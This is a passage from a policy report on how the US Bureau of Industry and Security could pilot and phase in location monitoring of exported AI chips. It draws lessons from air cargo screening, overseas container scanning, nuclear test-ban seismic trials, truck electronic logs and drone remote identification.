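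The test should also include deliberate cheating. Testers could leave a replica server in the rack, claim that a missing machine is under repair or use a fast private line to make a distant chip seem close. BIS should report the result for each trick separately, because a system that catches careless resellers might still miss replica servers.

Relying on volunteers creates a different bias, because the firms that join a pilot tend to have good records and competent engineers. They are unlikely to divert chips, and their false-alarm rates and costs will probably be lower than those of firms that stay away. BIS could reduce this bias by choosing participants at random from its licence holders. Avellar notes that BIS can impose checks on exporters as a condition of export, so it does not have to rely on volunteers. BIS could also pay the smallest firms' costs and publish results by firm size,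 since an average would mostly reflect the largest firms.

### Pass, revise or stop

BIS should publish its criteria for judging the pilot before the first results come in. Otherwise, officials who have spent a year on the system will be tempted to call a mediocre result a success, and firms that oppose the rule will call it a failure. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Measure | Pass | Revise | Stop |
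|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per check | Below 0.1% | 0.1% to 1% | Above 1% |
| Planted diversions missed | Below 5% | 5% to 20% | Above 20% |
| Downtime per chip per year | Under 1 hour | 1 to 8 hours | Over 8 hours |
| Channel security | No forged reply or data leak | A flaw that new firmware can fix | A flaw that needs new hardware |
| Staff time per alert | Under 30 minutes | 30 minutes to 2 hours | Over 2 hours |
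| Cost per chip per year | Under $25 | $25 to $100 | Over $100 |

Each column needs a consequence. If every measure passes, BIS proposes the tested standard as the general rule. If one falls in the "revise" column, BIS changes a specific setting, such as the hours a chip may go without replying, and tests it again at new sites, because a setting adjusted to fit the first sites will look good there. If one falls in the "stop" column, BIS drops pings for that type of chip or site and requires inspections instead.

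For the first two measures, BIS should compare the threshold with the upper end of the 95 percent range, not with the raw result. Three misses in 60 planted diversions is exactly 5 percent, but the true miss rate could easily be twice that.

### Air cargo: a pilot that became a mandate

Air Cargo Advance Screening (ACAS) is a US programme that checks data about air freight before the freight is loaded. It ran as a voluntary pilot for seven and a half years before it became compulsory, and auditors later examined how well it worked.

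In October 2010, al-Qaeda hid bombs in printer cartridges on two aircraft bound for the United States. Intelligence agencies found the bombs only after the packages had travelled on several flights. At the time, airlines on long routes could send their cargo data as late as four hours before landing, so a bomb could be in the air before US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) knew about the package. That December, four express courier companies volunteered to send some of the data before loading. CBP and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) analysed the data together and could ask for more information, request extra screening or forbid the airline to load a package.

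By October 2012 three passenger airlines, a cargo airline and a freight forwarder (a company that arranges shipping for others) had joined the trial. CBP's *Air Cargo Advance Screening (ACAS) Pilot Program* (2012) then formalized it for six months. Participants paid their own costs and faced no penalties for breaking the pilot's conditions. CBP said it intended to write a rule after "sufficient" analysis but set no threshold for success or failure.

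CBP extended the six-month pilot six times, finally to July 2018, so it lasted almost six years. In *Extension of the Air Cargo Advance Screening (ACAS) Pilot Program* (2017), CBP explained that the extensions had brought in more kinds of participant and that the pilot would serve as a "partial stop-gap security measure" while the agency wrote the rule.

CBP did learn from the trial. It had chosen six items of data that shippers know early, such as the sender's address and the weight, and left out flight details because they changed too often. Officials then had trouble working out which flight a suspicious package was on. They wanted to add a number linking each package to a flight, but express couriers said they assigned it at the last minute, so CBP required it only in certain situations. CBP also found that freight forwarders sometimes had the data before the airlines did, and it let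 them file directly.

The pilot covered most of the cargo but few of the companies. Late in the pilot, the trade publication FreightWaves reported that about 20 participants handled more than 80 percent of inbound air cargo. Figures in CBP's *Air Cargo Advance Screening (ACAS)* (2018), the rule that ended the pilot, show that five express couriers made 94 percent of the 81 million filings in 2015. Eleven passenger airlines took part that year, but the rule would apply to 129.

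This imbalance affects the cost estimates. The rule cost the industry about $4 million in 2015, or five cents per filing. But CBP estimated that a small passenger airline would spend about $420,000 in its first year of compliance, or 1.2 percent of average revenue. A chip pilot dominated by two or three large cloud companies could make monitoring look cheap in the same way.

The 2018 rule was an interim final rule and took effect on 12 June, the day CBP published it. CBP did not take comments first, citing classified intelligence about a specific threat. For twelve months it would "show restraint" towards companies making a good-faith effort, though it could penalise wilful and egregious violators at any time. The rule provided for damages of $5,000 per violation. Four weeks before the period ended on 11 June 2019, CBP's *Air Cargo Advanced Screening (ACAS) Informed Compliance Period Ending*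 (2019) explained how to start sending data to companies that still had not done so.

### What the air cargo pilot missed

The Department of Homeland Security inspector general's *CBP’s ACAS Program Did Not Always Prevent Air Carriers from Transporting High-Risk* (2020) examined a sample of 309 of the 1,579 cases from October 2016 to September 2018 in which CBP had asked an airline to deal with a high-risk shipment. Most of that period fell within the pilot. Airlines had not fully resolved 138 of the sampled cases, or 45 percent. In 61 cases the airline answered late or not at all, in one case more than nine days after the flight had left. In 42, it used a screening method that TSA had not approved for the purpose. The two airlines that received the most requests had routinely searched packages by hand, which was not an approved method.

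In another 70 cases, airlines never told CBP how they had screened the cargo. That is hard to reconcile with CBP's statement in the 2018 rule that airlines had carried out or confirmed enhanced screening every time the pilot found a possible link to terrorism. CBP had counted filings and identified suspicious packages for years, but it had no reliable process for checking what happened after it raised an alert.

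DHS OIG found that after the programme became compulsory, non-compliance rose in all three areas it tested. The arrival of less prepared airlines may explain part of this, as volunteer bias would predict. CBP also largely wasted its first year of restraint, which would have been a good opportunity to correct mistakes through an enforcement trial with notices but few fines. It sent no non-compliance notices during those twelve months, and its staff told the auditors that their priority had been to bring new airlines into the programme.

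FreightWaves' *Audit recommends enhancements for DHS air cargo security programs* reported, after GAO's 2021 audit, that CBP had also never used its strongest power, an order forbidding an airline to load a package. This may mean that no one had tried to send another bomb, or that the system had missed one that failed to explode. More years of ordinary operation would not show which was true, but planting test packages would at least show whether the system could recognise a threat.

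### How long a chip pilot should last

A pilot as long as the air cargo one would be too long for AI chips. A new generation arrives about once a year, so the trial would end about seven generations after the chips it started with. At Epoch AI's median rate for 2025, smugglers would divert about 2 million chips in that time, although monitoring would have stopped only some of them.

The delay did less harm in air cargo because the pilot itself screened most packages, whereas a trial of 500 chips protects almost nothing while it runs. A larger voluntary scheme, such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, gives more protection, but smugglers can still look for sellers that don't take part.

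CBP has since shown that it can work faster. After incendiary devices caused fires at European cargo facilities in July 2024, it published a list of additional data that August for airlines to send voluntarily. It revised the list with the industry while some companies were already sending the data. Some firms couldn't easily say where a shipment had been packed, so CBP let them give the pickup address instead. CBP's *Enhanced Air Cargo Advance Screening (ACAS)* (2025) made the new data compulsory in November 2025, less than fifteen months after the trial began. CBP could move this quickly partly because it was adding to a working system.

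BIS has no such system, but it could save time by separating the results that soon go out of date from those that don't. Network delays, staff hours and reporting forms depend little on the chip model, so BIS could test them once, in a field pilot of about six months. Firmware and the protection of the chip's key may change with every generation, so each new model would need its own short test before sale, with new attacks on the channel and perhaps 60 planted diversions.

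The six-month limit also needs a default outcome, because CBP had a limit on paper and extended it six times. BIS could allow itself one extension, with a published reason. If it still hadn't decided when the extension ended, any method that had met the pass criteria would go forward as the proposed standard, and chips without such a method would need inspections.

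## Running pilots in partner countries

Most of the diversion that worries BIS happens abroad, where a chip can go missing in a building that BIS has no right to enter. A trial in American data centres can measure how often a ping fails and how long an alert takes to resolve, but it can't show what happens in such a case. To test that, BIS needs a partner country whose government also sees some benefit in the trial.

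### What only a foreign site can test

Local law could keep some of the results from reaching BIS. Data-protection laws, such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, restrict transfers of information about identifiable people. A ping should cause few problems under these laws because the reply contains only a random number and a signature. Reports that name a customer's staff and inspection videos that show technicians' faces could cause more. Data-localisation laws require certain data to stay in the country, and a host might want similar protection for a register of its most valuable computers. Under the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act, Commerce must consider such laws. A pilot would require both governments' lawyers to decide which items can leave the country.

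BIS also needs the host country's permission to inspect a foreign data centre, and local inspectors would probably make most of the visits. They would have to learn to tell a working server from a replica, and the two governments would have to agree on whether an American official could go along.

A domestic trial also misses most of the resale chain. Erich Grunewald told Transformer that diverted shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. A pilot abroad should therefore start with the first importer, follow some chips through a resale, and record whether the new owner registers them.

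The host country's willingness to act on an alert is the hardest thing to predict. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that allies often have no equivalent of the US Entity List but can generally impose some controls on advanced chips. Their alignment with US controls therefore depends heavily on enforcement capacity and political will. A pilot can test both, which a legal survey can't, by issuing an alert that requires an inspector to visit an important local company.

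### Scanning containers in other countries' ports

The closest precedent for such a pilot is the Secure Freight Initiative. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress feared that terrorists might hide a nuclear weapon in a shipping container. In 2006 it ordered a trial at three foreign ports to find out whether scanning every container bound for the United States was feasible. CBP, the customs agency behind the air cargo pilot, ran the trial with the Energy Department. Each container passed a radiation detector and a machine that made an X-ray or gamma-ray image of its contents, which usually took three to five minutes. GAO audited the results in *Supply Chain Security* (2009), based partly on visits to six of the seven ports that had agreed to take part.

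| Port | Scanning, as of October 2009 | US-bound containers, fiscal year 2008 | Average share imaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qasim, Pakistan | Since October 2007 | 29,191 | 86% |
| Puerto Cortés, Honduras | Since October 2007 | 188,438 | 78% |
| Southampton, United Kingdom | Since October 2007 | 20,687 | 56% |
| Hong Kong | January 2008 to April 2009 | 894,080 | 3% |
| Busan, South Korea | Since March 2009 | 720,582 | 5% |
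| Salalah, Oman | Postponed, with no start date | 55,053 | None |
| Singapore | Withdrew before scanning began | Not given | None |

The simple average of the five working ports' rates is 46 percent, but Hong Kong and Busan handled most of the containers. At these rates and 2008 volumes, the five ports would have imaged about 13 percent of their US-bound traffic.

The three small ports had little or no transshipment, in which a crane moves a container from one ship to another. Transshipped containers are hard to scan because they are available only briefly and don't pass through the port's gates. They made up about 50 percent of US-bound containers at Hong Kong, 87 percent at Singapore and 99 percent at Salalah. The easiest hosts therefore gave CBP little experience with the problem that mattered most at the busiest ports. Chips in a reseller's warehouse pose a similar difficulty, since nobody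 can ping them until someone plugs them in.

Other problems came from local conditions. Officials at five of the seven ports worried that the imaging machines would expose workers to radiation. Hong Kong offered only one of its nine terminals and Busan only one of its eight, and both made the imaging voluntary for drivers. Rain disabled a detector in Southampton, and extreme heat caused trouble at Qasim. Some drivers in Hong Kong went through the machine too fast for a clear image. For about two months, the terminal operator at one port stopped telling CBP which containers were going to the United States, and CBP had no power to make it resume.

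### Why the hosts left

The hosts' reasons for staying or leaving are more useful for a chip pilot than the scanning rates. Honduras wanted to continue, and its customs officers told GAO that the images helped them find drugs. Hong Kong assigned 18 officers to the trial, and one terminal operator spent about $260,000 on a control room and computer systems. But Hong Kong officials saw no benefit to their port's security, and CBP's figures showed that scanned containers moved through trade no faster. British customs lent 12 officers but withdrew them after six months because it needed them for domestic work such as finding drugs. In Oman, the port's managers objected to the trial's scope, timetable and criteria for success.

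The US government had also changed the purpose of the trial. In August 2007, two months before the first scans, Congress required all US-bound containers to be scanned abroad by July 2012. CBP officials then treated scanning at the trial ports as the first phase of a permanent requirement, while officials in Asia and Europe still considered it a trial with an end date. Hosts that disliked the permanent requirement therefore had good reason to leave when the trial was due to end.

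The 2006 law allowed full deployment only if the pilots showed that the technology had a low false-alarm rate, worked overseas and did not disrupt trade. The 2007 amendment removed that condition. Under the current text, the U.S. Code's *Screening and scanning of cargo containers*, failing similar tests is only a reason to postpone the deadline. The Secretary of Homeland Security can extend it for two years at a time by certifying that any two of six problems exist.

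GAO concluded that the feasibility of scanning everything was "largely unproven". CBP had not estimated the full cost, compared the costs with the benefits or done the feasibility analysis that the 2006 law required. The department replied that earlier reports had covered most of this, but GAO found those reports inadequate. The two agencies had spent about $97 million by June 2009, including nearly $22 million on Salalah and Singapore, which had scanned nothing. CBP's rough estimate for the whole world was $20 billion, based on 2,100 scanning lanes at $9.7 million each. In 2016, CBO's *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas* put the cost at $12 billion to $32 billion over ten years.

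After six months of results from the three small ports, CBP told the Senate that it would scan only on certain high-risk routes, according to FreightWaves' *SFI report throws cold water on box scan law*. Congressional negotiators later conceded that the goal of 100% scanning was not feasible "at least for now", in a report on the department's 2010 budget quoted in FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans*. Congress still left the 2012 deadline in place.

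The department extended the deadline in 2012 and again in 2014, when Secretary Jeh Johnson called full compliance "highly improbable", as SecurityInfoWatch's *Maritime cargo scanning mandate extended* reported. A leaked letter quoted in The Loadstar's *US port capacity* called the duty an "unfunded mandate". A third extension moved the deadline to July 2018. Grover (2016), in *Maritime Security*, told Congress for GAO that the department had still not found a viable way to comply.

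In October 2018 Congress told the department to look for better scanning technology at least every five years and allowed it to run new pilots at up to four ports, this time American ones with different volumes of trade. The pilots were to measure false alarms, delays and effects on the supply chain. The U.S. Code still gives 1 July 2012 as the date for scanning everything abroad.

A chip pilot should avoid the worst of these delays and expenses, because a location ping doesn't delay a shipment and landmark servers cost far less than scanning lanes. However, the pilot would depend just as much on host countries that can withdraw. The Chip Security Act would also set a deadline before any foreign trial, as the 2007 law did.

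### Shared trials for the nuclear test ban

Seismologists had more success with international trials. In 1976 a disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could combine their earthquake records to detect underground nuclear tests. The group held three large trials. In the first, in 1984, countries mainly exchanged brief measurements, such as the time a signal arrived. In 1991 they also exchanged the recorded waves. From 1995, stations sent data continuously to a prototype centre near Washington.

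The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, and its monitoring system built on the third trial. The treaty has never entered into force because several countries that need to ratify it have not done so. Its monitoring network operates anyway and has detected all of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. Scher and Thiergart write more generally that effective verification can help bring about an agreement, as it has in the past.

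The seismic trials had advantages that a chip pilot would lack. Participants all contributed data and received everyone else's, and earthquake records were useful to their own scientists. The trials could also take two decades, which would be far too long for AI chips. But an agency could copy how countries gradually shared more, starting with pass-or-fail results and asking for reply times or customer records only after the host country had seen how the agency used the first data.

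### What the agreement has to settle

Few people, if any, have published a detailed proposal to pilot chip monitoring in an allied or partner country. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook comes close in suggesting that chip firms could introduce new security features gradually to test them in real conditions. The experts convened by Tang and Tran thought it "quite doable" to attach conditions to exports for overseas data centres, such as approved locations, screened users and auditable compliance. Neither work chooses a host country or describes what its government would agree to, so the terms suggested here draw mostly on the container trial.

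BIS should agree on particular sites before it spends much money, because a government's general promise could end up covering only a few, the equivalent of one terminal in nine. The sites should include a small data centre, one whose chips came through a reseller, and at least one with a non-American owner. Both governments should also sign criteria for passing, revising or stopping the pilot, and an end date that they can extend only by joint decision. If the United States intends the pilot to lead to a permanent requirement, it should say so at the start.

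The host country will want to know who sees the data. Tang and Tran warn that stricter conditions increase a country's counterintelligence concerns and can encourage it to rely on computing it controls. BIS could limit those concerns by receiving only each chip's serial number, approved site and check result. The host would keep the reply times and customer names, and release them for a particular chip if that chip kept failing its checks.

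A chip's signature proves which chip replied, but the landmark server measures the reply time, so whoever runs the server could record a false one. To prevent this, each government could run its own server, and a chip would pass only if both recorded an acceptable time. For Malaysia, the American server could be in Singapore, so BIS would not need any equipment on Malaysian soil. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km from Singapore, so a reply needs at least 3 milliseconds. Hainan, the closest part of China, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would show that a chip was not in China.

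Private firms might offer to run the whole system. In 2009, four international terminal operators proposed to buy and operate container scanners, install them in their terminals within about 18 months and charge port users a fee. CBP officials opposed this because the operators profited from moving containers quickly and might not examine the images properly. Chip designers and data centres have a similar conflict of interest. A pilot could use their software, but someone else should check a sample of the results.

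The host also needs a benefit during the trial. The most obvious is faster licensing for participating sites, which BIS can provide without new money. The United States should also pay the host's inspectors, since British customs left partly because of staffing. The data itself could be useful to a government that wants to catch smugglers or collect unpaid tax, much as the container images were to Honduras.

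### When a chip is missing

The agreement has to specify who does what after an alert, and by when. Suppose 40 of Northmoor's chips in a Malaysian data centre stop replying on a Monday. Northmoor's rule allows chips to go 72 hours without replying, so the alert goes to both governments on Thursday. The data centre has until the following Monday to explain. It replies that the servers are under repair and gives their serial numbers.

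A Malaysian inspector visits within five working days. The inspector picks several of the 40 chips at random, has a technician connect them, and sends each a new number to sign. If the signatures are correct, the two governments record a false alarm and its cause. If the chips are gone, Malaysia investigates under its own law, and BIS stops approving shipments to the data centre's owner.

BIS should not punish the whole country for one missing shipment, because a government that expected to lose its chip imports whenever it confirmed a diversion would confirm very few. But BIS should pause the owner's licences if no inspector has visited by the deadline, so that neither the owner nor the host country gains from delay.

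The pilot should measure how many alerts the host country resolves on time, a figure CBP failed to track for airlines in the air cargo programme. BIS can test the host's response by staging diversions, but doing so without the host government's knowledge could cause a diplomatic dispute, so a few senior officials there would have to approve the exercise and keep it secret from the inspectors.

### The candidate hosts in late 2026

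| Host | Position in early December 2026 | What a pilot could test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Approved companies can receive AI chips without a licence | Very large, state-backed sites | Little left to offer companies already approved |
| Saudi Arabia | The state-backed company Humain has a chip approval and is building new sites | Monitoring from a site's first day | Few resellers in the main projects |
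| Malaysia | Exports need a US licence; the government is considering its own monitoring law | Resellers, local inspectors and real investigations | Large investments at risk |
| Singapore | Exports need a US licence; Malaysia says the two countries are cooperating against smuggling | Company ownership and cross-border sales | Left the container trial over its effect on trade |
| Close allies | Little known diversion | Data law and joint procedures | Few real cases |

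### The Gulf

The Gulf states already have chip agreements with the United States. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, reports that in November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to both G42, an Abu Dhabi company, and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The department attached security and reporting conditions but published few details. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the deals rest on agreements between governments, which would make it easier to add a pilot.

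In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which consists mostly of close US allies. BIS cited the UAE's commitments to protect sensitive US technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). According to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026), G42, its subsidiary Core42 and American companies operating in the UAE, including Amazon and xAI, no longer need licences for AI chips.

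This weakens the case for a pilot in the UAE, because BIS can no longer offer those companies easier access in return. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) explains that the buyer and every end user must be on an approved list, which other companies in the UAE can ask to join. BIS still has some influence over these newcomers, because it could give priority to applicants that accept location checks.

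The timing is better in Saudi Arabia. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced plans for about 27,000 chips, with the first phase starting by the end of the year and large deployments from mid-2027. Engineers could install monitoring before customers began using the machines, so no customer would have to interrupt work for an update. If the Chip Security Act becomes law by the end of December with its June timetable, results from the first phase could reach Commerce before its July 2027 report. But a pilot at a few large sites with government-backed owners would reveal little about shell companies.

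### Malaysia and Singapore

A pilot in Malaysia could teach more, but it would also put more investment at risk. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) puts investment in the country's data centres and cloud computing at RM123.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026. In July 2025 the government began requiring a permit, with at least 30 days' notice, to export, transship or transit American AI chips. The permit requirement gives Malaysia a legal basis for stopping chips at the border. However, smugglers have no reason to apply for a permit, and permits don't show whether chips are still in the data centre that bought them.

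In November 2026 Malaysia's government went further by considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). A day later, Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026) reported that banks had halted about half of the financing deals for planned data centres. After BIS released its new rule, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply with it (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Malaysia was also investigating alleged re-exports and would notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it had the official requirements (Bernama, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026).

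These promises were made under pressure, and Malaysia has yet to pass the law. But the pressure also makes a pilot more attractive. Before 19 November, most Malaysian buyers could import advanced chips without a US licence, so a monitoring trial would have added work for no commercial gain. They now need licences, and The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped shipping to the region. BIS could offer to decide licence applications from pilot sites within, say, 30 days.

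Singapore would be most useful as a second host. It could provide the landmark server for Malaysian sites and help trace local companies such as Megaspeed. It withdrew from the container trial and might do the same here, but the objection then was that scanning would slow a crowded port, which a ping would not do. There is less public evidence of what Singapore would accept now. The main sign of cooperation is Malaysia's statement that the two countries are working together.

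### The easy hosts and the informative ones

A close ally such as Japan or the Netherlands would probably be the easiest host to recruit, but no chips might be smuggled there during the pilot. Suppose a pilot tracks 5,000 chips for six months. If owners in the allied country divert one chip in 10,000 each year, the expected number of diversions is 0.25, so there would most likely be none to detect. If owners in another country divert 5 percent a year, the expected number is 125. These rates are invented, but real rates could differ as widely.

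Even in Malaysia, the pilot might record fewer diversions than this, because smugglers would avoid the monitored sites. BIS would have to compare orders at those sites with orders elsewhere to see whether the trade had moved. The stronger reason to choose Malaysia is that a general rule would depend on its inspectors, importers and courts, and only a trial there can test how they respond. Staged diversions could test the ping itself almost anywhere.

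A host government under pressure can also agree to a pilot and then obstruct it. At one port, the container trial made the host government less willing to cooperate with an older inspection programme that had worked. The European Commission said the European Union might demand scans of American exports in return. BIS should expect a similar request, perhaps for data on chips in American data centres, and decide beforehand what it would share.

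The best plan for 2027 is probably to start pilots in Malaysia and one close ally at the same time. The ally's lawyers and inspectors could help refine the procedures, and BIS would learn from the Malaysian sites whether those procedures work where diversion is common. If BIS ran the ally's pilot first, it would probably have to write the rule before it had any Malaysian results.

### Looser export limits in return for verification

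Faster licensing is a limited form of conditional export controls, which let buyers import more chips if the chips have approved security features. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook sets out the most detailed proposal, which would have changed an exception in the AI Diffusion Rule. The exception would have let each company in many countries import the equivalent of 1,700 Nvidia H100s a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a licence. A smuggler could have multiplied that allowance by registering more companies. The proposal would have cut the allowance to 200 in countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore, but kept it at 1,700 for chips with a "High Security" certificate.

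Designers would apply for one certificate per chip model and have to prove that the chip's protection worked, for example by paying independent experts to attack it. Location checks would qualify starting 60 days after publication, and features that make a chip less useful to a smuggler would qualify starting at ten months. The AI Diffusion Rule itself required some large foreign buyers to verify that their chips had not left the country, but BIS never enforced this requirement.

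A conditional limit has an advantage over a mandate because BIS can set an early date without waiting for the slowest company. A designer whose firmware is late loses some sales but doesn't break the law. The proposal's precedent is a 2016 change that exempted properly encrypted data from some export controls, after which the large American cloud providers all offered services that met the standard. The comparison is imperfect because encryption protects data even from the owner of the building where it is stored, while a location check needs that owner to keep the chip connected.

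The proposal is also out of date. BIS rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, probably including this exception, and now requires licences for exports to many of the countries that the proposal treated as risky, including Malaysia and Singapore. The original plan tightened the limit for ordinary chips and left it unchanged for verified ones, so even if the checks failed, no more chips could be diverted than before. A similar offer today would loosen the controls, so smugglers could get more chips if the checks failed.

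A simple formula shows how well the checks would have to work. Assume that buyers use the whole limit and that, without checks, smugglers would divert the same share of chips under either limit. The total number diverted stays level if:

share of diversion prevented = 1 − (old limit ÷ new limit)

Raising a limit from 200 to 1,700 would require the checks to prevent 88 percent of diversion, while doubling it to 400 would require 50 percent. Nobody knows whether pings could achieve either figure, so a large increase before a pilot would be risky. The formula also leaves out the benefits of more legal sales, which might justify a somewhat higher loss.

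BIS could reduce the risk by releasing chips in batches. A new buyer would receive 200 chips at first. Each time all of its chips had responded to checks from the approved site for 30 days, it could receive enough to double its total. An honest company would have 1,600 chips after 90 days of successful checks, while a shell company that disappeared with its first delivery would get only 200.

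## Setting compliance dates and phasing in enforcement

A monitoring rule can bind every firm on the same day, or it can start with some chips, firms or countries and add the others later. A gradual start gives BIS time to correct mistakes before they affect the whole market. But smugglers can meanwhile use whatever the rule doesn't cover yet, so it matters which chips, firms or countries it covers first.

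### Which chips, firms and countries go first

A rule could start with the newest chips. BIS has phased in a car rule in a similar way, banning foreign-adversary software in passenger vehicles from model year 2027 and connected hardware from model year 2030, as BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026). New chips are also the easiest to check. Avellar reports that Nvidia's location technology will debut on its Blackwell generation. But older chips keep their value. Transformer described vendors in Shenzhen openly selling H100s, the generation before Blackwell. If a rule covered only Blackwells, smugglers could switch to H100s, and chip designers might keep older models on sale for longer.

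Most schedules will cover new exports before chips already in use, because BIS has the most power over a chip before it ships. After that, owners gain little from installing a monitoring update. But starting with new exports makes unmonitored chips already abroad more attractive to smugglers. Such a rule therefore needs a second date for older chips, even if some never comply.

Giving small resellers more time to comply would be a mistake, though regulators often do this for small firms because large ones have compliance staff and handle most of the volume. Avellar describes a few large distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, selling to many small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does unless they know that it intends to divert the chips. Exempting small resellers for a year would leave a gap in the rules at a point where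 chips often disappear. BIS could instead let distributors file reports for the resellers they supply.

Starting with high-risk destinations makes better use of a small agency. BIS did this in November 2026, when it singled out five countries for new licence requirements. However, Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't set out the evidence for each country. Governments on such a list will object, and smugglers can move to a country that isn't on it. BIS could publish its criteria and add any country whose chip imports suddenly rise without a matching increase in data-centre construction.

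The fifth option is to require reports before BIS imposes penalties. *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters 2026) puts the maximum civil penalty for an export violation at about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. A fine of that size could ruin a small exporter that misunderstood a form, while a shell company that has already disappeared would never pay it. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* observes that penalties are rising while government training and outreach have slowed, which strengthens the case for delaying penalties. But firms may ignore a duty that has no consequences, so BIS should send a notice for every missing report during this period and keep its power to punish deliberate diversion.

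BIS can combine these options. The best combination is probably new exports to high-risk destinations first, with several months of notices before fines.

### Why a grace period invites stockpiling

Exempting chips exported before a certain date gives buyers a reason to order early. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips because they feared new US controls. About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800 chips due that year, and the rest was for delivery in 2024. BIS restricted the A800 that October, before the 2024 deliveries were due, so ordering early helped only if the chips also arrived early.

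Those companies feared losing access to the chips altogether. A monitoring rule is a smaller threat, and an honest data-centre operator has little reason to buy hardware months early to avoid being monitored. Stockpiling before such a rule would therefore probably be smaller, but buyers who plan to divert chips would account for a larger share of it.

Suppose Northmoor, the hypothetical exporter, ships 1,000 chips a month and has a six-month grace period. It would export 6,000 unmonitored chips even if no buyers stockpiled. If the buyers of a tenth of those chips doubled their orders, the total would be 6,600. The extra 600 could matter more than the other 6,000, because they would go to the buyers most eager to avoid the rule.

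Permanent grandfathering makes stockpiling worthwhile, since a chip bought before the deadline never needs a check. BIS could remove most of the incentive by limiting permanent exemptions to chips exported before it published the rule. Chips exported during the grace period would still need an update later, so buying early would only postpone the check. This works only if those chips can accept the update, so BIS could require that capability for exports from an early date.

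US trucking regulators used a similar condition when they extended an exemption for older recording devices. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, fleets that already used the older system could keep installing new devices that ran its software, provided the devices could later be updated to the new standard. The exemption therefore also covered devices installed after it began, but all devices had the same final deadline.

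### Electronic logs in US trucks

US truck drivers may work only a limited number of hours, and many used to record them on paper. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015) required most of these drivers to use devices that record driving time automatically. The rule took effect on 16 February 2016, but compliance was not required until 18 December 2017. Fleets with an older type of recorder had two more years, and trucks older than model year 2000 were permanently exempt.

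Both deadlines took effect on schedule. Officers began recording violations on the day of the first deadline, but inspectors did not start ordering trucks off the road for lacking a device until 1 April 2018, according to the Georgia Department of Public Safety's *Notice of the Required Use of Electronic Logging Devices* (2017). FreightWaves' *CVSA confirms hard enforcement of ELD transition* reports that inspectors planned no similar delay after the second deadline in December 2019, since those fleets had already had two extra years.

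The long delay came before the 2015 rule. The agency had issued a rule on electronic recorders in April 2010, but a federal appeals court struck it down in August 2011 because the agency had not dealt with the risk that companies would use the devices to harass drivers. General compliance came more than seven years after the first rule. The 2015 version banned such harassment and required a mute function so that a company's messages would not wake a driver in the sleeping berth. Data centre owners have a similar worry about who will see their location data, and BIS would be wise to settle it in the first version of its rule.

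The 2015 timetable had two advantages. Many fleets already used similar equipment, and the rule contained the technical specifications, so manufacturers could work from them for two years. The industry also stood to save money. FMCSA expected benefits of $3.0 billion a year against costs of $1.8 billion, and $2.4 billion of those benefits came from reduced paperwork. The expected safety benefits, under $0.6 billion, would not have covered the costs on their own. A ping would save chip owners much less, so BIS should probably expect more resistance.

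### Remote identification for drones

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires most drones to broadcast their identity and location. Under its January 2021 rule, manufacturers had until 16 September 2022 to comply and operators had until 16 September 2023. Giving operators the later date was sensible because they could not comply until suitable drones or add-on modules were on sale.

The manufacturers' deadline slipped because they had to follow a method that the FAA had accepted, and a standards organisation submitted the first one only in May 2022, sixteen months after the rule. The FAA took another 90 days to accept it, which left manufacturers 36 days to design, test and certify their products. Eight days before the deadline, the FAA announced that it might not penalise violations before 16 December 2022, as the Federal Register's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft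 Systems* (2022) explains.

A year later, the main problem was a shortage of equipment. According to the FAA's *Enforcement Policy Regarding Operator Compliance Deadline for Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2023), about 590,000 operators still lacked remote identification less than three weeks before their deadline. Modules were expensive and hard to find, and some owners could not get the firmware updates their drones needed. Operators could also comply by flying in approved areas, but the FAA had approved only 412 and still had 1,206 applications to review. Four days before the deadline, the agency adopted a policy of enforcement discretion until 16 March 2024.

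The FAA kept to this second deadline. AMA's *Remote ID Compliance and Resources* (2024) reported to model-aircraft flyers that modules were still scarce in January 2024, but that supply had improved enough for the FAA to refuse another extension. A fixed end date probably helped because manufacturers and operators knew how long they had.

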